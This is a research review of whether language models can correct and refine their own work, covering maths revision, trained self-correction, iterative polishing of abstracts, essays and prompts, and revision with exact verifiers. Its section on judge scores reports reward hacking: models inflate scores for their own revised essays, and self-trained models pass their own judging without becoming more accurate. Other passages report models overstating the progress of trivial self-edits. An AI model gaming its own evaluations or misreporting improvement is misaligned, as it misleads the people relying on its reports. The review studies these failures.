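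A further test added one piece of outside information by telling the models whether their first answer was right. On the maths task, a model that is told its first answer is wrong and guesses among the other three choices will be right a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude did clearly better than this, correcting 41% and 37% of the answers they were told were wrong. GPT-4o corrected 33%, about the same as guessing, while Mistral and Llama did much worse at 17%. The models kept at least 97% of the answers they were told were right, and much of the overall gain, especially for the weaker models, came from keeping these answers.

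This complicates the conclusion of Tyen and colleagues. On the maths task, models changed wrong answers three to 21 times as often as right ones, so they could partly detect their errors, yet their accuracy did not improve. For example, suppose a model has 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and changes 3 of the right and 6 of the wrong. It is eight times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, but if only a third of the changed wrong answers become right, it gains two right answers and loses three. At that accuracy and success rate, it would have to be more than twelve times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one to improve its accuracy.

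### Whether revision can add information

Tao and colleagues explain their results with an argument from information theory, in which x is the question, y* is the right answer and ŷ is the model's first answer. The model produced ŷ from x and some random choices, so ŷ adds no information about y* for anyone who already has x and the model. In symbols, H(y* | x, ŷ) = H(y* | x), where H is Shannon's measure of uncertainty. On this view, a revision is a second sample taken after the first, and only outside information can make it systematically better.

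The equation is correct, but it describes an observer with unlimited computing power. The statement of a maths problem already determines the answer, so H(y* | x) is zero before any work begins. The same reasoning would wrongly imply that nobody can benefit from doing long division on paper.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to what an observer with limited computing power can extract. Under this definition, computation can create information, which is impossible under Shannon's. For example, finding the factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone who sees the draft answer "89 × 97" can confirm it with one multiplication. The draft is useful even though the number already determined everything in it.

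Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to training in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They accept that a model cannot create information it does not contain. But if a model judges answers better than it produces them, training it on its own judgments can make it give its better answers more often.

The argument is therefore not enough to settle the matter, and experiments are needed. Tao and colleagues present it as a prediction that results could refute, and they acknowledge that their measure of information gain is the change in accuracy or error on another scale. One of their results goes against the prediction. They write that no model did significantly better by revising than by answering afresh, but their table shows that Claude 3.5 scored 54.8% on the order of events when revising and 53.0% when answering afresh. The gain is small, but it is significant even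 after allowing for all fifteen comparisons.

Larger gains appear where checking is easy. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their answers once without help. One task was SAT, in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding these values can be very hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. Another task used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge and offers no comparable check. The table gives percentages of all questions.

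| Model | SAT: right at first | Corrected | Corrupted | Exam: right at first | Corrected | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 32.5 | 2.1 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 13.5 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 16.5 | 15.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (SAT), 2.5 Pro (exam) | 97.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 34.2 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

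On SAT, revision corrected about two-thirds of the errors on average and made almost no correct answers wrong. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a fresh attempt, but sampling again explains these figures poorly. Mistral solved only about a third of the formulas at first. If its second attempt had been independent of the first, it would have lost most of those solutions, but it lost only 6% of them. A fresh attempt might solve the easy formulas again, but then it should have left most of the hard ones unsolved, and Mistral corrected half of the formulas it had first failed to solve.

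The exam results look much more like the result of sampling a second time. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost more than three-quarters of its right answers but gained slightly more than it lost. Gemini 2.5 Pro switched about a fifth of its answers between right and wrong, for a net gain of 1.2 points.

Extra computation cannot supply a fact the model never learned. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that improve models through written feedback, notes that self-critique cannot identify what is missing when an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge. A model that can look things up may be able to find the missing fact. *AREX-2* (2026) describes an agent that searches for evidence and uses its own confidence to decide whether to accept an answer, refine it or start again. Its accuracy on a set of hard research questions rose from 64.8% with an average of 47 model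 calls per question to 84.0% with 143. The agent received no verdicts on its answers, but its searches brought in new information, so this is not self-correction in the narrow sense.

### Revising against a hidden checklist

Many requests for revision concern essays, legal analysis or explanations, rather than maths and logic problems with definite answers. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including bar examination questions, university essay prompts and mathematics. Each problem has a checklist of yes-or-no requirements, about ten on average, which the model does not see. GPT-4.1 grades the answers, and an answer passes only if it meets every requirement. The model writes an answer and can then revise it up to four times, but may stop earlier if it considers the answer finished.

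Without help, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 29.5% to 31.3% over the five turns, and GPT-5's rose from 27.5% to 29.1%. Across 34 models, changes ranged from a 2.5-point loss to a 2.6-point gain. Most models stopped after three or four turns, even though most of their answers still failed. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 70% less reasoning on its second turn than on its first, and by the third it was mainly confirming that its answer was consistent.

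Lee and colleagues then varied what the model was told. When they told it which requirements its last answer had missed, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 94.7% by the fifth turn, GPT-5 79.0% and Claude Opus 4.1 98.4%, up from 18.7%. When they showed the whole checklist but left the model to judge its own answer against it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8%. In another test, they gave feedback on only half of the requirements, and the models addressed those but made little progress on the rest.

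All these tests used the same models, problems and number of turns. Naming the faults would not have helped so much if the models had lacked the skill to write a passing answer, so the main difficulty must be identifying what to fix, at least for large models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, reached only 30% even when it was told which requirements it had missed.

However, "knowing what to fix" requires more than one kind of knowledge. A model may overlook its own mistake, or it may be unable to guess what an examiner wanted. Showing it the checklist removes the second difficulty but only part of the first, which may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored 19 points lower with the checklist than when it was told which requirements it had not met. A checklist can also reveal part of the solution, because Lee and colleagues wrote most of their checklists from reference answers. *Seq@K* (2026), which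 measures how models use feedback over successive attempts, describes such feedback as relying on privileged information about the correct answer or the grading criteria. The near-perfect scores therefore do not predict what a reviewer without the reference answer would achieve.

Gains also varied by field. In law, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points without help and Gemini 2.5 Pro 5.0, but both improved little in mathematics and statistics. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern. Lee and colleagues caution that different prompts or a higher limit on output length might change the results, and that flat scores do not prove that models lack the ability to refine their work.

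Results for models released since then are mixed. In *AhaPro* (2026), which used Chinese picture puzzles, Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of 101 initially wrong answers and changed 6 of 101 right ones to wrong, a net gain of 8.4 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected only 3 of 99 wrong answers, not counting a change between two closely related phrases, and had no net gain. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) found that repeated refinement kept correcting wrong answers with limited damage to right ones, but that individual corrections were noisy. A majority vote over several refined answers removed some of the isolated losses.

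### Training a model to correct itself

The experiments so far used models as their developers released them. The strongest evidence that self-correction can work comes from training a model to do it. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) introduces SCoRe, a method in which a model practises answering and revising and is rewarded when its answers match the key or its programs pass their tests. After training, the model revises without this feedback.

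Simpler training methods had failed in two ways. Kumar and colleagues first trained a model to imitate examples in which a wrong answer is followed by a right one. The model became better at correcting the wrong answers in that fixed set but worse at correcting its own new ones, because training had changed the mistakes it made. They call this distribution shift. Rewarding the model for its own second answers avoids that problem but causes what they call behaviour collapse, in which the model learns to give the best first answer it can and then barely change it. In training, this earns as much reward as real correction.

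SCoRe addresses the collapse in two stages. The first stage rewards good second answers and penalizes first answers that drift from those of the original model, which keeps the two attempts from becoming the same. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the first and second answers and α is a positive constant. This term raises the total reward when the model corrects a wrong answer and lowers it by the same amount when the model makes a right answer wrong.

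Kumar and colleagues tested the method with Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 problems from MATH, and with Gemini 1.0 Pro on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. The figures are percentages of all problems.

| Test and model | Right at first | Right after revision | Corrected | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, original model | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| MATH, with SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
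| HumanEval, original model | 53.7 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| HumanEval, with SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | 15.2 | 3.0 |

The paper's headline result on MATH is a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction. Most of this comes from avoiding harm, since revision used to lower accuracy by 11.2 points and now raises it by 4.4. The share of wrong answers corrected rose from about 10% to 14.5%, while the share of right answers corrupted fell from 30% to 2.3%. The model therefore mainly learned to leave right answers alone in mathematics. It also learned to fix wrong answers in programming, where its correction rate rose from 17% to 32%.

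Both stages contribute to the result. Removing the first stage reduced the gain from revision on MATH from 4.4 points to 2.2, and removing the bonus reduced it to 2.6. When Kumar and colleagues trained only for the first answer, its accuracy rose to 61.8%, but revision then lowered accuracy by 2.4 points.

SCoRe also outperforms majority voting when both generate the same number of answers, the test that Huang, Chen and colleagues set in 2023. With 32 answers per problem, majority voting over independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Generating 16 answers and revising each once raised it by 10.5 points. A trained revision therefore improved accuracy more than another independent sample did, which would not be expected if revising were just another way of sampling.

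Later work extends the approach. S²R, which *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* credits to Ma and colleagues (2025), trains a model to check and correct its work, with rewards for individual steps as well as final answers. *ThinkTwice* (2026) trains a model to solve problems and refine its solutions together. With OLMo3-7B, an open model, its refinement scores were higher than those of all the alternatives on each of five mathematics benchmarks. Those scores count a problem as solved if any of four attempts is right, so they measure whether the model can reach a right answer more than whether a user could rely on a single revision.

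*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reviews this line of research and attributes the improvement to feedback on outcomes. SCoRe needs no answer key when the model is in use, but it needed one during training, so the method is limited to tasks where answers can be checked reliably and in large numbers. Kumar and colleagues also trained for only one round of revision, and they warn that later rounds may help less.

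## Prose and prompts revised without a fixed criterion

A request to "make this better" often comes without a right answer or a checklist to judge the revision against, so nobody can count how often revising corrects the text and how often it damages it. Researchers have measured how much the text changes from round to round, when the model stops on its own, and what scores a judge gives. Any of these measures can suggest progress even when the writing stays the same or gets worse.

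### Abstracts that stop changing

In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 polish 50 abstracts from ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, ten times each. In each round they gave the model only the paper's title and the latest version of the abstract. They prompted it to make the writing clearer and more concise while keeping the same content.

They measured change by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. They divided this by the length of the longer text. A distance of 0 means the two versions are identical. If Vₜ is the version after t rounds, the size of the next edit is Δₜ = d(Vₜ, Vₜ₊₁), where d is this normalised distance.

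The edits shrank quickly. At the model's default settings, which allow some randomness in its choice of words, the averages closely follow the curve

Δₜ ≈ 0.0585e^(−0.923t) + 0.007

On this curve, the first round changes 6.6% of the text, the second 3.0% and the third 1.6%. The percentage changed moves about 60% closer to a floor of 0.7% with each round, so small edits continue indefinitely. The close fit is weak evidence for this exact formula, because the curve has three adjustable numbers and was fitted to only ten averages. Still, the edits clearly became much smaller after the first few rounds. Fifteen abstracts from 2020 followed the same pattern, so it does not depend on authors having already polished their abstracts with a model.

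Wu and colleagues distinguish exact fixed points, where the model returns the text unchanged, from approximate ones, where for two rounds in a row the edit distance is below 0.02 and the word count changes by less than 3%. At default settings, all 50 abstracts reached an approximate fixed point, after an average of 2.4 rounds, and 47 reached an exact one, after an average of 4.7. At temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness, all 50 reached both, and the exact fixed point took an average of 2.6 rounds.

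At default settings, only 28 abstracts came back unchanged in the tenth round, while another 19 that had stayed the same in an earlier round had started changing again. Four did so even at temperature zero, so the procedure was not fully deterministic there either, since a deterministic procedure always gives the same output for the same input. One unchanged draft therefore doesn't show that the model would return the same text unchanged again.

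The prompt also encouraged the model to stop by instructing it to revise only for genuine improvement, keep sentences that were already optimal, and avoid swapping synonyms. The model might have kept editing for longer if the prompt had only asked it to improve the abstract.

### Why settled text may be no better

Wu and colleagues tested whether the abstracts had improved by having another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compare the original, first revision and tenth revision of ten abstracts. It chose the tenth revision every time. The average score for conciseness rose from 3.9 out of 5 to 4.2 after one round and 5.0 after ten, and style scores rose similarly. Both scores rose more over the last nine rounds than in the first, although the later edits were mostly small. Those edits may have been well chosen, or Gemini may favor heavily polished text. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that human experts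 would provide stronger evidence.

A small edit distance does not mean that a text's claims have stayed the same. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) describes an editor that changes "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent", which adds precision without any new measurement. The change takes five character substitutions and leaves the word count the same. In an abstract of 1,000 characters, that is a normalized edit distance of 0.005. A loop could make a change like this in every round and still count as having reached an approximate fixed point.

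Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested whether rewriting shifts meaning in this way. Five models each paraphrased single sentences five times, each time starting from their own previous version. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then compared how certain each version sounded with the original. Its judgements matched the average human judgement better than a typical human rater's did, though the raters often disagreed with one another.

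In sentences about scientific findings, most shifts in certainty came in the first round. Later rounds changed little, but they often left the text at a level of certainty that the original did not express. In sentences from radiology reports, the shifts accumulated, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences sound more certain after one round and 40% after five. In the scientific tasks, adding instructions to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the same certainty reduced the share of altered paraphrases only from 51% to 40%. The prompt for the conference abstracts also told the model not to change any statement's meaning, and these results suggest that such an instruction is not enough.

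Revised text may also drift toward a model's own style. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), GPT-5-mini revised people's essays using feedback from human experts. Its revisions shifted the essays' meaning, as measured by computer, more than people's own revisions did, and mostly in one direction, even when the prompt asked for minimal edits. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) found that polishing a message can remove social signals such as politeness. Translating messages into another language and back changed 21% of the text but kept at least 89% of those signals, so rewording alone does not explain the loss.

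Models do not necessarily revise the passages they were least sure of. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) examined English-to-Czech literary translations in which DeepSeek-V3 changed a quarter of the words during refinement. The model's confidence in a word was no better than chance at predicting whether the model would change it. Confidence is an imperfect guide to quality, but the model still worked quite differently from a human editor who picks out weak passages and fixes them.

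### One outside check in the third round

An earlier study, *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025), tried interrupting this settling with outside information. It ran 144 sequences of ten rounds with three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on arithmetic, programming, explanation and reflection tasks. In half of the sequences, the model repeatedly criticised and rewrote its own output. In the other half, it did the same, but with one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a factual lookup.

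Without the check, the average edit fell from 19.3% of the text in the first two rounds to 8.7% in the sixth and seventh. It fell by 84% for Claude, 59% for GPT-4o-mini and 37% for Gemini. Accuracy on arithmetic and programming stayed level or declined slightly, so the answers changed less each round without becoming more reliable. In the sequences with a check, the average edit rose 28%, from 14.8% in the second round to 19.0% in the fourth.

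DeVilling interprets this rebound as a return of real revision, but the rebound is in edit distance, and the paper does not report whether the check made the answers correct more often. Any new material might lead a model to rewrite more, and no comparison group received irrelevant text in the third round. The prompt for ordinary rounds also told the models to improve their answers without adding new information, so some of the repetition may be the models following instructions.

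The samples were also small, with only six sequences for each combination of model, task type and condition. By DeVilling's main threshold, only 9 of GPT-4o-mini's 24 unchecked sequences had settled. The study supports the modest conclusion that these models made smaller and smaller edits to their own work without becoming more accurate. DeVilling goes further and proposes a structural limit on self-correction, which is hard to reconcile with the gains newer models made without help on Stav and colleagues' logic formulas.

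### Scores that rise while essays do not

A loop may also stop when a judge's score is high enough. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared such scores with human ones, starting from 23 college application essays written by people. The same model acted as judge, scoring an essay from 1 to 10 and suggesting improvements, and as author, rewriting the essay in response. The cycle ran five times. One set of runs used GPT-3.5 in both roles and the other used GPT-4, both of which are now several generations old.

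Three human raters scored each version using the same written guide as the judge. All the raters had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject, and no rater saw two versions from the same sequence. This let Pan and colleagues compare the judge's scores with those of readers who did not know how many times an essay had been revised.

GPT-3.5 and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The model's scores then rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Pan and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that a system raises its score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. Human and model scores both kept rising for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human scores either levelled off after one round or fell in the last few. GPT-4 also scored its essays too generously, but the gap was smaller and the human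 scores rose in the later rounds.

Pan and colleagues gave the author and the judge each access to either one or three previous rounds. When both had the same history, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one had more history than the other, the gap was not statistically significant. A separate copy of the judge, which saw one essay at a time and took no part in the revision, gave scores close to the human ones.

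The cause of the score inflation remains open. Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge exploit the same weaknesses because they are the same model, but this cannot be the whole explanation, since the separate judge was the same model too. Another possibility is that a judge expects a draft to be better after seeing its own advice followed. If so, a judge with three rounds of history should have inflated its scores even when the author saw only one round. No significant gap appeared, though with 23 essays per condition the experiment may have missed a real one.

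There seems to be no direct replication with newer models. The closest study is *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026), which put 984 conference submissions through ten rounds in which Qwen3.6-35B reviewed a paper and then edited it in response. When the prompt allowed only cosmetic edits, the model's overall score rose for 36% of the papers and fell for 22%.

Much of that movement was noise. When the same model reviewed the unedited papers again, 27% of the scores rose and 28% fell, a difference of about minus one percentage point. After cosmetic editing, the difference was plus 14 points, a small but statistically significant effect. A prompt that permitted invented evidence had less effect, perhaps because the model rarely invented any or because its additions made the papers inconsistent. The study shows that superficial edits can raise a model's scores, but Hatzel and colleagues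 did not ask people to rate the edited papers, so it does not show whether human opinions would have diverged from those scores.

Model scores sometimes agree with human ones. In *LLM Review* (2026), a study of stories that models revised after blind peer feedback, a model judge's scores correlated with human raters' scores at between 0.61 and 0.69, and were neither noticeably higher nor lower on average. But the judge scored finished stories that had not been rewritten to win its approval. In mathematics, where answers have a definite criterion, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that a model trained against its own verdicts passed its own judging far more often in three of five runs, while its accuracy barely changed.

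### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) had six models each rewrite their own system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, and decide when to stop. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, and tried the draft in conversations with a copy of itself. It could then adopt the draft, discard it, or declare that no further change would help. Depending on the run, Stroganov told the model to make itself better, to make itself happier, or to do whatever it liked, and left it to decide what "better" or "happier" meant.

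There were 54 runs, three for each combination of model and assignment. By default, a run ended after 20 rounds unless the model stopped it sooner. Stroganov also audited a sample of the changes from the "better" runs. For each change, the model answered one of its own test questions under the older prompt and under the newer one. The same model, using the older prompt, then chose the better answer without being told which prompt had produced each answer. It made the comparison twice, with the order of the answers reversed, and the result counted only if it chose the same answer both times.

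| Model | Runs it ended itself | Drafts it discarded | Audit: newer better | Audit: older better | Audit: no consistent preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 4% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

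Gemini was no longer available when Stroganov carried out the audit.

The models differed widely in how readily they stopped, but the percentages are rough. With three runs per condition, one different outcome changes a model's rate for that assignment by 33 percentage points. Stopping also varied with the assignment. GPT-5.1 ended all three runs in which it was free to do anything, and none in which its assignment was to become happier. The 20-round limit may also have cut off some runs before the model would have stopped, since one Grok-4 run ended itself only at version 20.

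Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run by hand past the limit to see whether the model would stop on its own, but it had not stopped after 101 versions. The prompt stayed at roughly 200 to 300 words, but typically about 30% of the distinct words in each version were new. Between versions 49 and 50, the model kept the same eight sections, changed "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and "Innovative" to "Pioneering", and described the result as a "remarkable evolution".

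The audit found no reliable improvement in any of the 20 GPT-4o changes it sampled, most of them from this kind of rewriting. But GPT-4o's choice switched with the order of the answers every time. The answers could have been equally good, or GPT-4o could have chosen by position and been unable to recognise a better one. The audit also compared each version only with the one before it. A hundred changes too small to notice could still make the last version much better or worse than the first.

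### Stopping too early and never stopping

GPT-4o's loop ran long because the model could always find something else to change. Grok-4 kept its loop going by adding words. In one run it inserted "health literacy" into a list and called the new prompt a "genuine step forward". Gemini cycled through personas, criticising the previous one each time. In one run, it replaced the Weaver of version 14 with the Gardener in version 15 because, it said, a tapestry does not grow. It had returned to the Weaver by version 19, and it switched back to the Gardener in version 20.

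Revising without a fixed criterion uses computing time and can also make the text worse. In the tests that Tao and colleagues ran, models revised their answers more often than people did, but helpful and harmful changes were about equally common. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) ran Self-Refine on 100 creative-writing tasks with GPT-4.1 for 50 rounds beyond the point where it had matched a rival method. The coherence score, given by a model judge, levelled off and then fell, probably because the prompt kept growing as drafts and feedback accumulated.

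The opposite failure is to stop because the model judges its own work good enough. In one "happier" run, Claude Sonnet cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." It then ended the run because its own tests had found no loss of ability. That may have been a sound decision, but it would have made the same one if its tests were too weak to detect a loss.

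The audit offers limited support for the Claude models' early stops. Most of their wins came from comparisons between a first prompt and no prompt. In the six comparisons between later versions, the newer one won twice, the older one won twice, and neither was consistently preferred in the other two. There is little sign that more rounds would have helped, at least in the models' own judgement. Stroganov did not test any of the prompts on an outside benchmark.

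None of the six models allowed for chance when testing its changes. Stroganov searched 631 of their notes and explanations from the "better" runs and found none that considered whether an apparent improvement might be random variation. A model can easily adopt a change that does nothing if it takes one good conversation as proof of progress, or stop too soon if it takes a few as proof of quality.

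Wu and colleagues recommend a stopping rule based on the size of edits, but it would end only some of these loops. It would probably have ended two of Grok-4's "better" runs by about version 10, when successive prompts shared at least 95% of their vocabulary. GPT-4o's long run would have continued, because the wording kept changing even though the answers did not detectably improve.

Stroganov's audit could serve as a stricter rule, under which a new version replaces the old one only if it wins a blind comparison whichever version is shown first. None of the 20 sampled GPT-4o changes would have passed. But a judge that chooses by position would also reject real improvements, so the loop would keep its first draft however good the later ones were. The rule also doesn't help a model that stops too early, because somebody else has to notice what the draft still lacks.

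## Word counts, puzzles and plans judged by an exact checker

For some tasks, a short program can check every draft without error, so it is a sound and complete verifier. It can count the words in a summary, check whether an arithmetic expression equals 24, or follow a plan move by move to see whether it reaches the goal. A loop with such a verifier fails only when the generator does not produce a passing draft in time.

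Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 with and without a verifier of this kind, on 100 problems for each of four tasks. In Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a small network with a given number of colours so that no two linked points match. In Blocksworld, it must plan moves that rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld has the same structure but disguises the names of the actions and conditions, using names such as "succumb" for an action.

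Each loop ran for up to 15 rounds, and the prompt contained all earlier answers and feedback. In one version, GPT-4 judged its own answers. In the others, a program judged them and reported the first error, every error, or only that the answer was wrong, depending on the version. For comparison, Stechly and colleagues also gave GPT-4 no feedback and repeated only the original question until the program accepted an answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

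| Task | Single answer | GPT-4 as critic | Program: "wrong" only | Program: first error | Program: all errors | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

On three of the four tasks, GPT-4 did worse when it critiqued and revised its own answers than when it answered once. In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, the main cause was that it rejected correct answers, so the loop kept discarding them until it ran out of rounds. When Stechly and colleagues tested its verdicts separately, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery plans. Its critiques of colourings often mentioned links that the network did not contain. *Reasoning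 Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) describes the same fault in DeepSeek-R1, which sometimes added links in its reasoning and then concluded that a colourable network could not be coloured.

Stechly and colleagues concluded that the content of the feedback matters little, and that most of the gain comes from making many guesses and having a sound verifier pick a correct one. Evidence from three of the tasks supports this, since 25 fresh attempts did better there than any kind of feedback. Each fresh attempt also took less compute because the prompt did not grow.

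Blocksworld does not fit this conclusion. Naming the first error in a plan raised the success rate to 87%, compared with 60% when the model was told only that the plan was wrong and 72% for 25 fresh attempts. With 100 problems, the 27-point gap between the two kinds of feedback is very unlikely to be chance. Naming the error may help because it shows the model where the plan fails, and being told an error's location also helped the model in the experiments by Tyen and colleagues. In an arithmetic puzzle, learning that an expression comes to 12 gives little idea of which other expression to try.

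Feedback also made a large difference in *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026), in which a model wrote programs to search for formulas that approximate derivatives. An external verifier accepted 66 of 120 programs when the model had full measurements from earlier attempts, and 20 of 120 when it had no record of them.

### Nineteen models with complete feedback

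Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, ran a much larger test with 19 models. They set 480 tasks in each of three families:

- exact length: write a text with exactly the requested number of words, from 10 to 500, that contains three to five given words or phrases
- lexical: use given words, in some tasks at fixed positions or at the ends of sentences
- compositional: write a fixed number of sentences while avoiding certain words or keeping each sentence within length limits

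After every draft, a program lists all remaining violations, using the same rules that decide whether the draft passes. For a length task, it reports the current count, the target, how many words to add or cut, and any missing phrases. The loop stops at the first draft that meets the whole criterion, or after eight revisions. The target lengths come from human-written answers, and each lexical or compositional task has a human-written text that passes, so contradictory criteria are unlikely to explain the failures. The criterion does not cover quality, so a dull or clumsy text can pass.

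The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by eight of the models.

| Model | Exact length, first draft | Exact length, after 8 revisions | Lexical, after 8 | Compositional, after 8 | Average, after 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
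| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.2 | 10.4 | 26.3 | 62.9 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

The strongest models are almost as bad as the weakest at hitting an exact length on the first try, and nearly all of their success comes from revision. If GPT-5.6 Sol had written nine independent drafts, each with its first-draft success rate of 5.2%, at least one would have passed in at most about 38% of tasks. With feedback, it passed in 99.6%. For Qwen3 1.7B, the same calculation gives about 2%, and the model reached 1.5% with feedback, so it apparently gained nothing from being told exactly what to fix.

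Model size is a poor predictor of this ability. Llama 3.1 8B did far better on exact length than Qwen3 32B, which has four times as many parameters, and scored slightly higher on average than Llama 3.1 70B.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether some models finish ahead only because their first drafts are closer to the target. They had pairs of models revise identical first drafts on 240 length tasks. Starting from drafts by Llama 3.1 8B, Llama succeeded on 76% of tasks, Gemma 2 9B on 34%, Qwen3 14B on 17% and GLM-4 9B on 13%. Starting from GLM's drafts, Llama succeeded on 85% and GLM on 8%. Llama led by 43 to 77 percentage points across the six comparisons, so differences in first drafts do not explain its lead.

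Part of the lead may come from prompt formatting. Each model received its prompts in its own chat format, and in a separate test, Llama's success rate at hitting the exact length fell from 79% to 48% when the researchers replaced that format with plain text. The ability to use feedback therefore depends on the prompt format as well as the model.

### A length correction, step by step

Let N be the target length and Wₜ the number of words in draft t. The error is dₜ = Wₜ − N. If the next revision changes the length by aₜ words, the new error is dₜ₊₁ = dₜ + aₜ, so the correction is exact when aₜ = −dₜ.

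Suppose the summary of the bridge notice must now have exactly 100 words. The run below is invented, but Jiang and colleagues measured each kind of error in it.

| Draft | Words | Program's request | Change in the next draft | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | add 12 | +5 | too small a correction |
| 1 | 93 | add 7 | +16 | too large a correction, and a bigger error than before |
| 2 | 109 | cut 9 | 0 | new wording, same length |
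| 3 | 109 | cut 9 | −16 | too large a correction, and draft 1 returns word for word |
| 4 | 93 | add 7 | +16 | draft 2 returns word for word |
| 5 | 109 | cut 9 | −16 | draft 1 returns again |

The two drafts then alternate until the loop reaches its limit at draft 8, which has 93 words. Every request was correct, but the model never carried one out exactly.

To measure such errors separately from the rest of the loop, Jiang and colleagues gave ten models the same texts and asked them to add or cut 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words. Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction 90% of the time and left it unchanged 6% of the time. But it often overshot, and 21% of its revisions ended further from the target than the original text. Qwen3 8B left the length unchanged in half of its revisions. For Qwen3 30B-A3B, the median change was zero for every request from cutting 10 words to adding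 20. The larger Qwen3 32B still made errors, and could cut too many words when asked to cut and add too few when asked to add.

One likely difficulty is counting. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) starts from the finding that language models cannot reliably keep a running word count internally. It proposes a prompt that makes the model write a descending number with each word and stop at zero, so the count is part of the text. This changes how the generator works without changing the verifier.

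Another remedy is to ask for less precision. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) needed summaries within 10% of a target length for *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. Four models wrote 200 summaries each, and a word counter reported the size of any error. After five failed drafts, the loop began a new conversation with a lower stated limit, and it stopped after 100 drafts. Only 4 of the 800 summaries reached that cap, and those were within 17% of the target. Draft 1 of the invented run would have passed this test.

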